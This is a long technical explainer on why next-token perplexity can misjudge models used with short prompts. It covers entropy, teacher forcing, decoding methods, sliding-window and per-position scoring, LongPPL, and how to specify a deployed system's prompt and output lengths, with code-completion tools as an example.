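# Why next-token perplexity can misjudge text generated from short prompts, and how to evaluate generation instead

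## What perplexity measures and how models generate text

Perplexity is the standard score for how well a language model predicts text. A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Perplexity summarizes in one number how much probability the model gave to the pieces that actually came next in a passage people wrote. Lower is better. The idea predates computers that could run such a model. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated how predictable written English is by having people guess the next letter of a text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that developers now train large language models essentially to be good at Shannon's guessing game.

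The same models also generate text. A text-completion demo returns a sentence or two after a one-line prompt, while interactive fiction, in which a player and a model take turns extending a story, can go on for hours. Prediction and generation use the same probabilities, and a model that predicts well often generates good text. But a perplexity test supplies human text at every step, often hundreds or thousands of words, while a deployed model may start from ten words and then predict mostly from its own output.

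### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. In the English texts that Scheibner and colleagues studied, a token averaged four to five characters. The context of a token is the text before it that the model can use. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can use at once, as limited by the model or the product.

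For each token $x_i$ the model gives a probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability: zero if the model was certain and right, and larger the less probability it gave. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, the definition in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from the company whose software many researchers use to run open models:

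$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right) = P(x_1 \ldots x_n)^{-1/n}$$

The right-hand form follows because a passage's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

If a model gives the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 0.01 to the power of minus one quarter, about 3.16. Perplexity is also the exponential of the average loss. Here the losses are 1.39, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, their average is 1.15, and the exponential of 1.15 is about 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly more than three equally likely tokens. The third token accounts for half of the total loss, but the perplexity doesn't show this.

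Perplexity also depends on the number of tokens. If a different tokenizer had split the same passage into eight tokens and the model had still given the passage a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be 1.78, though the prediction would be no better. For this reason Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the field's standard textbook, recommend perplexity mainly for comparing models that share a tokenizer.

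The textbook also separates two kinds of evaluation. An extrinsic evaluation measures whether an application improves when it uses the model. An intrinsic evaluation, such as perplexity, scores the model by itself and takes far fewer resources. Jurafsky and Martin hold that only extrinsic evaluation can establish that a change to the model helps with the task at hand. They also want the test text to resemble the intended use, so a model for transcribing chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures. Testing a model on long encyclopedia articles to learn how it continues one-line prompts departs from that advice, though the mismatch is easy to overlook because both are "text".

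### Entropy and excess error

Some text is hard for anyone to predict. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the next token, meaning how often human writers would choose each token after this context, and let $q$ be the model's distribution. The loss to expect is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\ln q(x)\right] = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the true continuation. It measures how much human writers vary at this point, and no model can lower it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's excess error. It is never negative, and is zero only when the model's probabilities exactly match the human ones. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a study of how loss falls as models grow, splits the loss this way for images, video and mathematics, and the same split holds for text.

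A model that makes no error can have a higher perplexity than one that does, if the text it predicts is more open-ended. Suppose the four possible continuations of some opening are equally common, and a model gives each of them probability 0.25. The model has made no error, but its expected loss is ln 4, or 1.39, and its perplexity on that token is 4. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses a classic sentence about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Human readers are sure that "they" means the councilmen. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators when asked who feared violence has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, and all of that loss is excess error.

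The comparison was unfair because the two models were tested on different text. When two models with the same tokenizer predict the same passage, the entropy term is the same for both, so the difference between their expected losses is exactly the difference between their excess errors. This is the best argument for perplexity, and a strong one. But perplexity does not give the size of either the entropy or the excess error. Arora and Goyal stress that nobody can determine the excess error from only a body of text and a model's loss on it. Knowing how much of the loss is inherent requires knowing how much human writers would vary in what they write next, and measuring that requires human writers.

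The inherent part is probably large. Arora and Goyal use a formula that other researchers fitted to Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, in which $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $D$ the number of training tokens:

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Arora and Goyal read the constant 1.61 as the entropy of the language and the other two terms as excess error. For ten billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.95, of which 0.34 is excess. If parameters and tokens both grow tenfold, the excess halves to 0.17, but the total falls only to 1.78, and perplexity moves from about 7.0 to 5.9. A modest drop in perplexity can therefore accompany a large cut in the model's real mistakes, such as misread pronouns. Arora and Goyal state that their reading assumes a model would learn the language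 perfectly with unlimited size and data. The constant also depends on the tokenizer and the training method.

Entropy also varies between kinds of text. Scheibner and colleagues measured the loss of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on web pages, Wikipedia and poems from Project Gutenberg, and found the poems much harder to predict. They leave open whether the poems are inherently less predictable or just less like the model's training text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that conditioning on more text never raises entropy, so the early tokens of a passage tend to carry more inherent uncertainty than the late ones, and an average over the whole passage combines the two.

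### Scoring a text and writing one

Perplexity always uses teacher forcing. After the model predicts each token, the scorer records the loss and adds the true token to the context, whatever the model favoured. Each prediction is therefore based on text that a person wrote. The name comes from training, where the same procedure is standard. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trace teacher forcing to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser.

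In free-running generation, each token the model produces joins the context for the next prediction, with no true text to replace it. In the four-token example, the model gave the third human token a probability of 0.1. Under teacher forcing, the loss on that token is 2.30, and the model then predicts the fourth token from the human wording. If the model were sampling from its own probabilities, it would produce a different third token nine times in ten, and the fourth token would have to follow from that. The probability of 0.8 that the model gave the fourth human token doesn't apply in those cases.

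Lamb and colleagues worried that small errors would compound in this way as the model's context drifts from its training data. Later researchers call the resulting harm exposure bias. Lamb and colleagues compared the internal states of a speech synthesis network in the two modes and found that by step 500 the states occupied clearly separate regions. The result gives a concrete example of the problem, but the network was recurrent, an older design than the transformers behind current language models, so it doesn't show how large the effect is today.

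A generator also needs a rule for turning probabilities into chosen tokens, known as a decoding rule. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the choice with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, to which the model gives these probabilities: "all" 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The plainest method, pure sampling, draws a word at random with exactly these chances. The other common rules are:

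- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, here "all", so the same prompt always yields the same text.
- Beam search extends several partial continuations side by side, keeps those with the highest total probability after each step, and returns the best one at the end.
- Temperature sampling divides the model's raw scores by a number before converting them to probabilities and drawing; a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" to 0.59 and cuts "that" to 0.02, while a temperature above 1 evens the chances out.
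- Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, rescaled to add up to one; with k = 2, "all" gets 0.57 and "the" 0.43.
- Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a total of p; with p = 0.9 it keeps "all", "the" and "your" and drops "that".

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration* after finding that, with the same model, beam search produced repetitive loops and pure sampling produced incoherent text. Perplexity on human text can't detect these differences between decoding methods, because it is calculated from the model's full probabilities without choosing any tokens. For example, lowering a product's temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes much of the text it generates but leaves its perplexity on a test passage unchanged.

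Developers first train a base model to predict the next token of enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question, as on an exam sheet. To make an instruction-tuned model, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. They usually then add preference training, in which the model learns to produce the kinds of responses people prefer. Perplexity on ordinary text measures how well a model predicts that text, which is what the base model was trained to do. An instruction-tuned model can get worse at predicting web pages while it gets better at answering users, so perplexity is a weaker guide to the quality of its output than it is for a base model.

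### Open-ended generation

How much this matters depends on how far the prompt determines the output. Komatsuzaki (2020), in *Current Limitations of Language Models*, calls generation open-ended when the model has to turn a brief prompt with little information into a much longer text with far more. His example is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, writing an article from a brief opening. Translation and summarization are the opposite case, because the input already holds most of what the output should contain. Holtzman and colleagues draw a similar line between open-ended and "directed" generation, and place some tasks, such as dialogue with a fixed goal, in between. Their own experiments are a fair example of open-ended generation. They gave GPT-2 the first 1 to 40 tokens of a web document and let it write up to 200 more.

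After a short prompt, entropy is high almost by definition. A one-line prompt allows thousands of good continuations, and a test document holds only one of them, so much of the loss on its first tokens comes from the writer's freedom to choose rather than from a fault in the model. Yet when a model generates its own text, the first tokens also set the subject, tone and facts that the rest must follow. Komatsuzaki argues that a model with poor predictions early in a text will open badly, and that better predictions later cannot make up for it.

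Scheibner and colleagues compared four models on web text. Three had almost identical losses beyond a thousand characters of context, but the models differed noticeably below a hundred. A perplexity score on long human texts comes mainly from late tokens, where those three models perform almost equally, so it may not show how well a model will write from a short prompt.

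## Find out which tokens a perplexity score counts

A perplexity score averages the loss over many tokens, and whoever ran the test chose which tokens to include and how much context to give each one. These choices can change the score as much as switching to a larger model. Someone choosing a model for short prompts therefore needs to know how long the test windows were, how far each window moved forward from the last, whether the first tokens of each window counted, and how the scorer averaged over documents of different lengths.

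### Chunks, sliding windows and last tokens

When a test text fits in the model's context window, the scorer can feed in the whole text once and average the loss over every token, which is called direct scoring. Most test collections are far longer than the window, so the scorer has to divide them. The quickest way is to cut the text into separate chunks and score each one directly. The first tokens of every chunk then have almost no context, even if they come from the middle of an article. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) named this problem the early token curse in *Shortformer*, a study of how input length affects transformers. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, about 94% of tokens have more than 64 tokens before them, compared with only half for chunks of 128.

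A sliding window avoids most of the problem. The scorer moves the window forward by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride, that is smaller than the window, so consecutive windows overlap. The overlapping text serves as context, and only the new tokens enter the average. With a window of 1,024 and a stride of 512, every scored token after the first window has at least 512 tokens before it. A stride of 1 gives each token the most context the window allows, but it is very slow. The longest-window model that Press and colleagues trained processed about 14,700 tokens a second in non-overlapping chunks and 5 a second at a stride of 1. A stride of 512 gave the same perplexity as a stride of 1 and was 500 times faster.

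Hugging Face's guide gives an example of the difference. GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, when the scorer uses separate 1,024-token chunks, and 16.44 with a stride of 512. The loss falls from 2.97 to 2.80, or about 6%. Doubling the model's size would have improved the score about as much, since *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling a transformer's parameters cuts its loss by about 5%.

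Press and colleagues measured the effect across window lengths. They trained the same transformer design on Wikipedia text several times, each time with a different window length, and scored every model both ways. Four of the eight lengths show the pattern:

| Window length (tokens) | Perplexity in separate chunks | Perplexity at a stride of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35.37 | 24.98 |
| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
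| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

When the test text is scored in chunks, the 3,072-token model beats the 1,024-token model by 0.46 points. At a stride of 1 its lead is only 0.05, so most of its apparent advantage came from having fewer chunk beginnings in the test. The paper also introduces a better training method, which lowered the 3,072-token model's chunk score from 18.65 to 17.52. Scoring the original model with a sliding window instead of chunks lowered its score from 18.65 to 17.92. A reader who compares a chunk score from one paper with a sliding-window score from another can easily mistake a change in scoring for a better model.

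Press and colleagues treated early tokens as a flaw in the test, which makes sense when measuring how well a model predicts a long article, but they did not study open-ended generation. A text-completion tool given a ten-word prompt always starts with little context, and a sliding window leaves out of the score nearly all the test tokens predicted with similarly little.

The name "sliding window" doesn't specify which tokens count, so the formula or the code is a better guide. *Rethinking Perplexity* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the loss over all the tokens in every window, including the early ones, so its sliding score behaves like a chunk score. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, the sliding score is 10.12, close to the 10.17 from direct scoring of 1,024-token inputs. A sliding window that counted only the new tokens would normally give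 a lower figure.

Last-token scoring counts only tokens at the end of each window, so it leaves out early tokens if the windows are long. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) scored ten tokens near the end of each window so that every scored token had about the same amount of context. They used books from before 1919 to test two transformers that accept up to 8,192 tokens, and found that perplexity hardly improved once the models had more than 2,000 tokens of context.

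Last-token scoring can measure early tokens directly, though, if the windows are short. Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has one scorer for whole texts and another that scores only the target tokens at the end of a prompt. The user can set the number of target tokens or supply the target text, and the default is a single token. A tester could use the first ten words of many human texts as prompts and the next 20 tokens as targets, and get a perplexity for roughly the stretch that a short-output tool has to write.

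Inspect also offers two ways of averaging: weighting every token equally, which lets long documents dominate, or weighting every document equally. Suppose a test set has one document of 100 tokens with a perplexity of 30 and one of 2,000 tokens with a perplexity of 10. Averaging over tokens gives 10.5, and averaging over documents gives 17.3. If short texts matter to the product, averaging over documents at least counts them as much as long ones.

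### Loss at each position

The most useful measurement for this purpose is the per-position loss, which is the average loss at, say, the 10th or the 1,000th token across many windows. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages, mostly with 1,024-token windows. For a model of a given size, they found that the loss falls roughly as a power law in the position $T$:

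$$L(T) \approx c\,T^{-a}$$

Here $c$ and $a$ are constants that depend on the model. Under a power law, each doubling of the context cuts the loss by the same fraction, whether from 8 to 16 tokens or from 512 to 1,024. But half of the tokens in a 1,024-token chunk are in positions 513 to 1,024, and only 3% are in the first 32.

The formula also gives a rough idea of which position an average score describes. The average of $L(T)$ over a window of $n$ tokens is about

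$$\frac{1}{n}\int_0^n c\,T^{-a}\,dT = \frac{c\,n^{-a}}{1-a}$$

and this equals the loss at position $n(1-a)^{1/a}$. For exponents between 0.05 and 0.2, that position is about a third of the way through the window. A perplexity from 1,024-token chunks therefore describes roughly how well a model predicts when it already has about 350 tokens to go on, or a few paragraphs. A one-line prompt supplies ten or twenty.

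Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of window length on more recent models, using C4, a large collection of web text. Lengthening the window from 16 to 1,024 tokens reduced perplexity by 57 to 62% across several Llama 3.2 and Qwen models. With direct scoring, Qwen2.5-14B's perplexity continued to fall beyond that length, from 10.17 on inputs of 1,024 tokens to 9.55 at 2,048, 8.83 at 4,096 and 8.16 at 8,192. In the 8,192-token inputs, only one token in eight comes from the first 1,024 positions. If those tokens are about as hard to predict in long inputs as in short ones, the rest have a perplexity of about 7.9, so the overall figure of 8.16 mostly describes prediction with thousands of tokens of context.

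These comparisons are reliable only within one model. In the same results, Llama 3.2 1B has a lower perplexity than Llama 3.2 3B at every input length (13.81 against 15.73 at 1,024 tokens). A model with three times the parameters should do better, so the two rows look swapped. Perplexity falls similarly with input length in both rows, so a swap wouldn't change that trend.

Tokens at position 10 of a text differ from those at position 1,000 in content as well as in how much context they have, so per-position loss mixes the two effects. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, separated them by calculating the loss on each token in eight English documents when the model had only the previous token, then the previous two, and so on up to 1,023. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and two sizes of GPT-2. Most of the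 improvement in loss came between 8 and 256 tokens of context.

For most parts of speech, GPT-J's loss levelled off somewhere between 16 and 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but their loss kept falling, and with 162 tokens or more they became easier to predict than common nouns. This fits the way a name becomes a likely choice once the character has appeared. Eight documents are a small sample, but the result suggests that a short prompt leaves a model weakest on the names and other specifics that an opening has to supply.

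The two ways of measuring early loss suit different products. The method of Cífka and Liutkus uses every token in the test set as an early token, so a modest amount of text gives a precise estimate. But its short contexts start at arbitrary points, often in the middle of a sentence. Models can handle such fragments because developers usually join shuffled documents into one long sequence and cut it into fixed-length pieces for training. The method suits an autocomplete tool that works with the last few words of an email, since that tool gets similar fragments. For a tool that writes stories from a first line, it is better to measure the loss at the true beginnings of documents.

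### Models that lead early and trail late

The choice of which tokens to count can affect which model scores better, because a model that is better overall may be worse at some positions. Kaplan and colleagues also trained some transformers with windows of only 8 tokens, and even modestly sized ones predicted the very early tokens better than the largest models trained with 1,024-token windows. They attributed this to the short-window models being able to devote all their capacity to those few tokens. They also found that LSTMs, an older recurrent design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, matched transformers on early tokens but fell behind on later ones.

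Kaplan and colleagues tracked the loss at different token positions during training and found that a model learns short-range patterns first and longer-range ones later. Two late checkpoints of the same model could therefore differ mostly in how they predict tokens that have a lot of context. The difference in their overall perplexities would then overstate how much they differ on short prompts.

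Komatsuzaki argued that making training windows longer than about 1,000 tokens is unlikely to improve the first thousand or so tokens of a text. The average document in WebText, the collection behind GPT-2, has about 1,000 tokens, as does the average web page in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, so for much of this text the early tokens are the entire document. A long window holds many documents, but he argued that using one to help predict another would bring negligible gain because documents in random order are rarely related.

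By contrast, more parameters lower the loss on early tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues found. Komatsuzaki expected the same of retrieval, in which a model looks up related text while predicting. However, retrieval can also lower average perplexity while making predictions worse for most tokens. He also claimed that a poor beginning harms the rest of a generated text. This is plausible because everything later depends on the beginning, but he supported it only by reasoning and did not test it on generated text.

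Komatsuzaki also suggested a shortcut for checking early tokens. He held that if two models have the same window length and neither carries anything over between windows, comparing their overall losses is enough, because each window is in effect a separate text. This works for his definition of early, about the first 1,024 tokens, but not for a one-line prompt, because the first 32 positions make up only 3% of the average.

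*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025), a study of modern recurrent models as alternatives to the transformer, provides a more controlled comparison. Each model had a billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens of text. The models had the same tokenizer, the same training data in the same order and the same overall structure, and differed only in the layer that combines information across tokens. Several of the recurrent models had average perplexities close to the transformer's, but most of them had lower perplexity than the transformer up to about the 64th token and higher perplexity at later positions.

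The researchers looked at positions separately because they suspected that a uniform average would hide differences between them. The recurrent model Hawk was the best of all the models up to about token 64 and then became much worse. On LAMBADA, a set of passages that average 78 tokens, Hawk had a better perplexity than the transformer (26.67 versus 27.16). On long government reports, Hawk's perplexity was worse (10.63 versus 9.69). Testing on only one of these collections would not have shown that the ranking reverses.

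The early lead is small, however. Hawk's loss is only about 0.02 lower than the transformer's on LAMBADA, while the transformer's is 0.09 lower on government reports. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that retraining the same model from a different random start changes its loss by about 0.02, so the LAMBADA result could be chance. The pattern by position is better evidence because it appeared in most of the recurrent designs. Von Oswald and colleagues didn't test whether people prefer the short texts these models write.

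The per-position differences matched how the models performed on other tasks. Hawk and the transformer both scored 51.6% on benchmarks that need only nearby text, but on tasks that require finding information earlier in the input, Hawk scored 25.0% and the transformer 52.3%. The researchers then built a model that alternates Hawk layers with layers of their own design. It kept its lead over the transformer beyond 512 tokens and also had a lower average perplexity, so a model can do well at both early and late positions in the text.

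An invented example, with larger differences, shows how the average can favour the wrong model. Suppose model A has an average loss of 4.0 over the first 32 tokens of a text, and model B has 4.4. From token 33 to token 1,024, A has a loss of 2.70 and B has 2.60. The overall losses are

$$L_A = \frac{32 \times 4.0 + 992 \times 2.70}{1024} \approx 2.74 \qquad L_B = \frac{32 \times 4.4 + 992 \times 2.60}{1024} \approx 2.66$$

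The perplexities are 15.5 for A and 14.2 for B, so B wins. On the first 32 tokens alone, A wins by 55 to 81. A's lead on each early token is four times as large as B's lead on each late token, but there are 31 times as many late tokens. The result depends on how the scorer divides the text:

| Scoring method | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks of 32 tokens | 55 | 81 | A |
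| Separate chunks of 128 tokens | 20.6 | 21.1 | A |
| Separate chunks of 1,024 tokens | 15.5 | 14.2 | B |
| Window of 1,024, stride of 512, new tokens only | 14.9 | 13.5 | B |

The two models tie when the chunks are 160 tokens long. Suppose a tool takes a 10-token prompt and returns 50 tokens. The matching test is perplexity on human text at positions 11 to 60, where A scores 26 and B scores 30. Someone who picked B for this tool because of its published perplexity would have picked the worse model for the job. Real loss curves change gradually rather than jumping at token 33, so the tie would fall at a different length, but any two curves that cross can produce a reversal like this.

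### The tokens that need distant text

An average over all tokens can also mislead someone who needs a model for long texts. *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' perplexities on long government reports with their scores on three benchmarks of long-context ability. If perplexity were a good measure of that ability, lower perplexity would go with higher scores, and the correlations would be near −1. They were −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33. Perplexity had almost no relation to scores on the first benchmark, and on the other two, higher perplexity went weakly with higher scores. Charts in the same paper give slightly different correlations of −0.18, 0.24 and 0.27.

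Fang and colleagues argue that this is because few tokens need the distant text. In one of the benchmarks, LongEval, a model is given a long list of labelled lines, each with a number, and must report the number on one of them. The standard answer first repeats the wording of the question, which any model can predict, and then gives the number, which requires finding the right line. In the two models the researchers examined in detail, perplexity on the number closely tracked answer accuracy, while perplexity on the repeated words had almost no relation to it.

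Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues look for tokens that become much more predictable with more context. For each token $x_i$ they compare its probability given the full preceding text with its probability given only the last $K$ tokens:

$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \ln p(x_i \mid \text{full context}) - \ln p(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

"What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?" introduces LongPPL, which computes perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant context. To find them, a separate strong model predicts each token twice, once with the full text and once with only the most recent $K$ tokens. The long-short difference (LSD) is the log-probability with the full text minus the log-probability with the recent text. Suppose a long story mentions at the start that Sarah has a dog named Buddy, and the name appears again many pages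 later. If the model gives the name a probability of 0.8 with the full story and 0.1 with only the recent text, the LSD is ln 8, or 2.08. LongPPL counts only tokens whose LSD is above 2 and whose probability with the full text is above about 0.14. The minimum probability excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with all the text available. In the main experiments, $K$ is 4,096.

Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the government reports had a difference above 2. When the researchers calculated perplexity on only the selected tokens, its correlations with the three benchmarks became −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84. Nine models are a small sample, but the improvement is very large and remained when the researchers chose the tokens with a much smaller model.

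*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text* (2024) found that a larger share of tokens benefit. It tested three long-context models and counted the tokens whose prediction improved when the context doubled, for contexts from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens improved, and more tokens improved than worsened. The two findings are compatible because many tokens gain a little from distant text and a few gain a lot. The 2024 count includes every improvement, however slight, while a difference of 2 means that the probability rose more than sevenfold.

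Sun and colleagues identified some of the tokens that benefit from longer context. Overall perplexity in their tests hardly changed beyond 2,000 tokens of context, but one of the two models kept improving on words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier. Its predictions of chapter numbers also depended on distant headings. When Sun and colleagues changed a heading from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on the "V" in the next heading, 2,300 tokens later, rose by more than 10. Readers of a long story notice a wrong chapter number or character's name far more than its share of the average loss would suggest.

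LongPPL may therefore be useful for interactive fiction, although it still measures prediction of human text. It is a poor choice for short outputs, because it leaves out tokens that a model can predict well from nearby text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested LongPPL as a predictor of how well different styles of written reasoning work for a model. The reasoning texts were short, and LongPPL had rank correlations of only 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

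*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL is unstable, and sometimes extremely large, when a text has fewer than ten selected tokens, so the researchers skipped such texts. They tested short contexts with perplexity on C4, which has many short documents, and long contexts with LongPPL on government reports. The same division would suit a company that offers both a short-output tool and long stories.

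### Where the average is fair

The ordinary average is still reasonable for many comparisons. High early loss isn't necessarily a fault, since much of it is entropy. Model A's loss of 4.0 on early tokens might be close to the lowest possible. A chart showing high loss for every model at the start of a text is therefore not evidence that the models write bad openings.

Because A and B predict the same text, however, the difference of 0.4 between them is on average a difference in excess error, not entropy. Entropy does make the comparison noisier. Individual losses vary widely at the start of a text, and each document has only a few early tokens. A thousand documents of a thousand tokens each contain a million tokens, but only 32,000 of them are in the first 32 positions. A reliable comparison of early loss needs many documents, and it should compare the two models' losses on each document.

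A better reason to trust the average is that the models differ only in size. Among the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained with 1,024-token windows, larger ones had lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text to predict from. Within such a family, a model with lower average loss also has lower loss on early tokens, so the average ranks the models correctly for short prompts as well as long ones. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka similarly recommends perplexity mainly for comparisons in which the evaluation setup stays fixed, such as a later version of a model against an earlier one. The case of A and B requires a difference other than size, such as a recurrent layer in place of attention or a much shorter training window.

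Many real choices do involve such differences, and the average can then mislead. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found a related problem in speech models, where a single perplexity over all tokens gave a misleading picture of generated output. It replaced that score with several other measures, some of them based on generated speech. The new measures agreed better with human ratings and changed how the models compared, with a much smaller gap between the best model and the human reference. Speech models use different tokens from text models, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

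When the candidates come from different families, a tester needs to run each model only once over the beginnings of several thousand documents. The tester records the loss on every token and averages it separately for positions 1 to 8, 9 to 32, 33 to 128, 129 to 512 and beyond. The groups get wider because loss changes more slowly as the context grows. If the models have different tokenizers, the tester should group by character position and divide each group's total loss by its number of characters. If one model has lower loss in every group, the ordinary average ranks the models correctly. If the curves cross, the tester should choose models for the next test by their loss in the groups that match the length of the product's prompts and outputs.

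## Describe how the deployed system generates text

To choose which token positions to score, a tester needs to know how long the product's prompts and outputs are. Other features of the product matter too, so it helps to write a specification of use before any test: a short description of how the finished product generates text. Without one, the tester falls back on the conditions of a perplexity test, with human-written context and no decoding rule. The specification has six entries:

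- Prompt length, with the spread as well as the average, counting any instructions that the product adds without showing the user.
- Output length, both the maximum and the usual.
- Who wrote the context: the user, the author of some document, the model itself or another model.
- Decoding settings, including penalties and banned tokens.
- Trimming and stop rules, meaning what ends an output and what the product cuts, rejects or repairs before showing it.
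- Retries and edits, if users can request another output or change text that later becomes context.

If the product already exists, testers can get prompt and output lengths from its logs. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed billions of requests to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, using token counts and other records without seeing any of the text. Its output counts include the reasoning that some models produce before answering, so testers who use such records should subtract the reasoning tokens if users never read them.

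### How long real prompts are

*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), a study of how to run models faster, measured three sets of requests that differ enormously in length:

| Requests | Average prompt (tokens) | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, short instructions | 18 | 60 |
| ShareGPT, first exchange of each chat | 267 | 311 |
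| Scientific papers | 6,989 | 370 |

The average Alpaca output occupies positions 19 to 78 of the combined prompt and output. Those positions hold about 6% of the tokens in a 1,024-token chunk, and a sliding-window evaluation leaves nearly all of them out. The average ShareGPT output occupies positions 268 to 578. Perplexity on 1,024-token chunks measures prediction with roughly 350 tokens of context, so it suits a product with ShareGPT-like lengths fairly well. The scientific papers need a test with thousands of tokens of context.

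These figures are only a rough guide to what users type. A language model wrote Alpaca's instructions, and ShareGPT contains only chats that people chose to share. The researchers also dropped requests with fewer than four tokens in the prompt or the output, which removes the shortest prompts. In ShareGPT, one prompt in a hundred has more than about 3,264 tokens. These long prompts raise the average, so a typical prompt is probably well under 267 tokens.

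ShareGPT's figures also cover only the first exchange. If a user's second message were as long as the first, the model would start its second reply with about 845 tokens of context, 37% of which it wrote. Even an ordinary chat therefore differs from teacher forcing after one exchange.

### A tool that completes one line

JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, has published unusually full details of an autocomplete tool. Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues (2024), in *Full Line Code Completion*, describe a model of 100 million parameters that runs on the programmer's own computer and suggests the rest of the current line in grey text. Their description fills in the whole specification:

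| Entry | Full Line Code Completion |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | At most 1,536 tokens: the file's type and path, then the code above the cursor |
| Output length | The rest of one line, in at most 20 generation steps |
| Who wrote the context | The programmer, apart from suggestions accepted earlier |
| Decoding settings | Beam search, which stops early if the unfinished candidates look unpromising |
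| Trimming and stop rules | Keeps only candidates that reach the end of the line, rejects unsafe, low-scoring and invalid code, closes open brackets and quotes |
| Retries and edits | The programmer accepts the suggestion with the Tab key or keeps typing |

Prompts can be much shorter than the 1,536-token limit. A programmer on the third line of a new file supplies perhaps a few dozen tokens, and even in a long file the tool at first fills only half the window so that it can reuse earlier computation as the programmer keeps typing. A tester who knew only the limit would use contexts that are too long. Some tools also set a minimum. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) reports a trial with 34 developers in which the tool rejected any request with fewer than 10 characters around the cursor. If a product never answers such prompts, the loss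 on the very first tokens of a text is irrelevant to evaluating it.

A perplexity test for the JetBrains tool would place the cursor at many points in code files and score the tokens up to the end of each line, but it would miss much of what determines the tool's suggestions. When Semenkin and colleagues began keeping only candidates that reached the end of the line, the share of test positions where the suggestion matched the rest of the line rose from 13% to 21%. The model was the same, so its perplexity was too. They found the improvement because their tests start the real editor and request suggestions automatically, with all the filters running.

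Filters also change which outputs users judge. In JetBrains' larger, cloud-based tool, programmers accept about 30% of the suggestions they see, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026). The tool shows only a third of the completions that, once generated, still fit what the programmer has typed, so about one in ten of these completions ends up in the code. Rating every raw output could favour a different model than rating only the displayed ones.

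Where a model stops deserves as much attention as what it writes. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open family of code models, on two benchmarks. RepoBench scores only the first line a model writes. JetComplete, JetBrains' own benchmark, has a KK score, which is the proportion of a suggestion's lines that match the real code before the first mismatch.

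| Qwen2.5-Coder size | First line exactly right (RepoBench) | KK score (JetComplete) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 29.4% | 0.29 |
| 3 billion | 32.8% | 0.27 |
| 7 billion | 36.4% | 0.19 |

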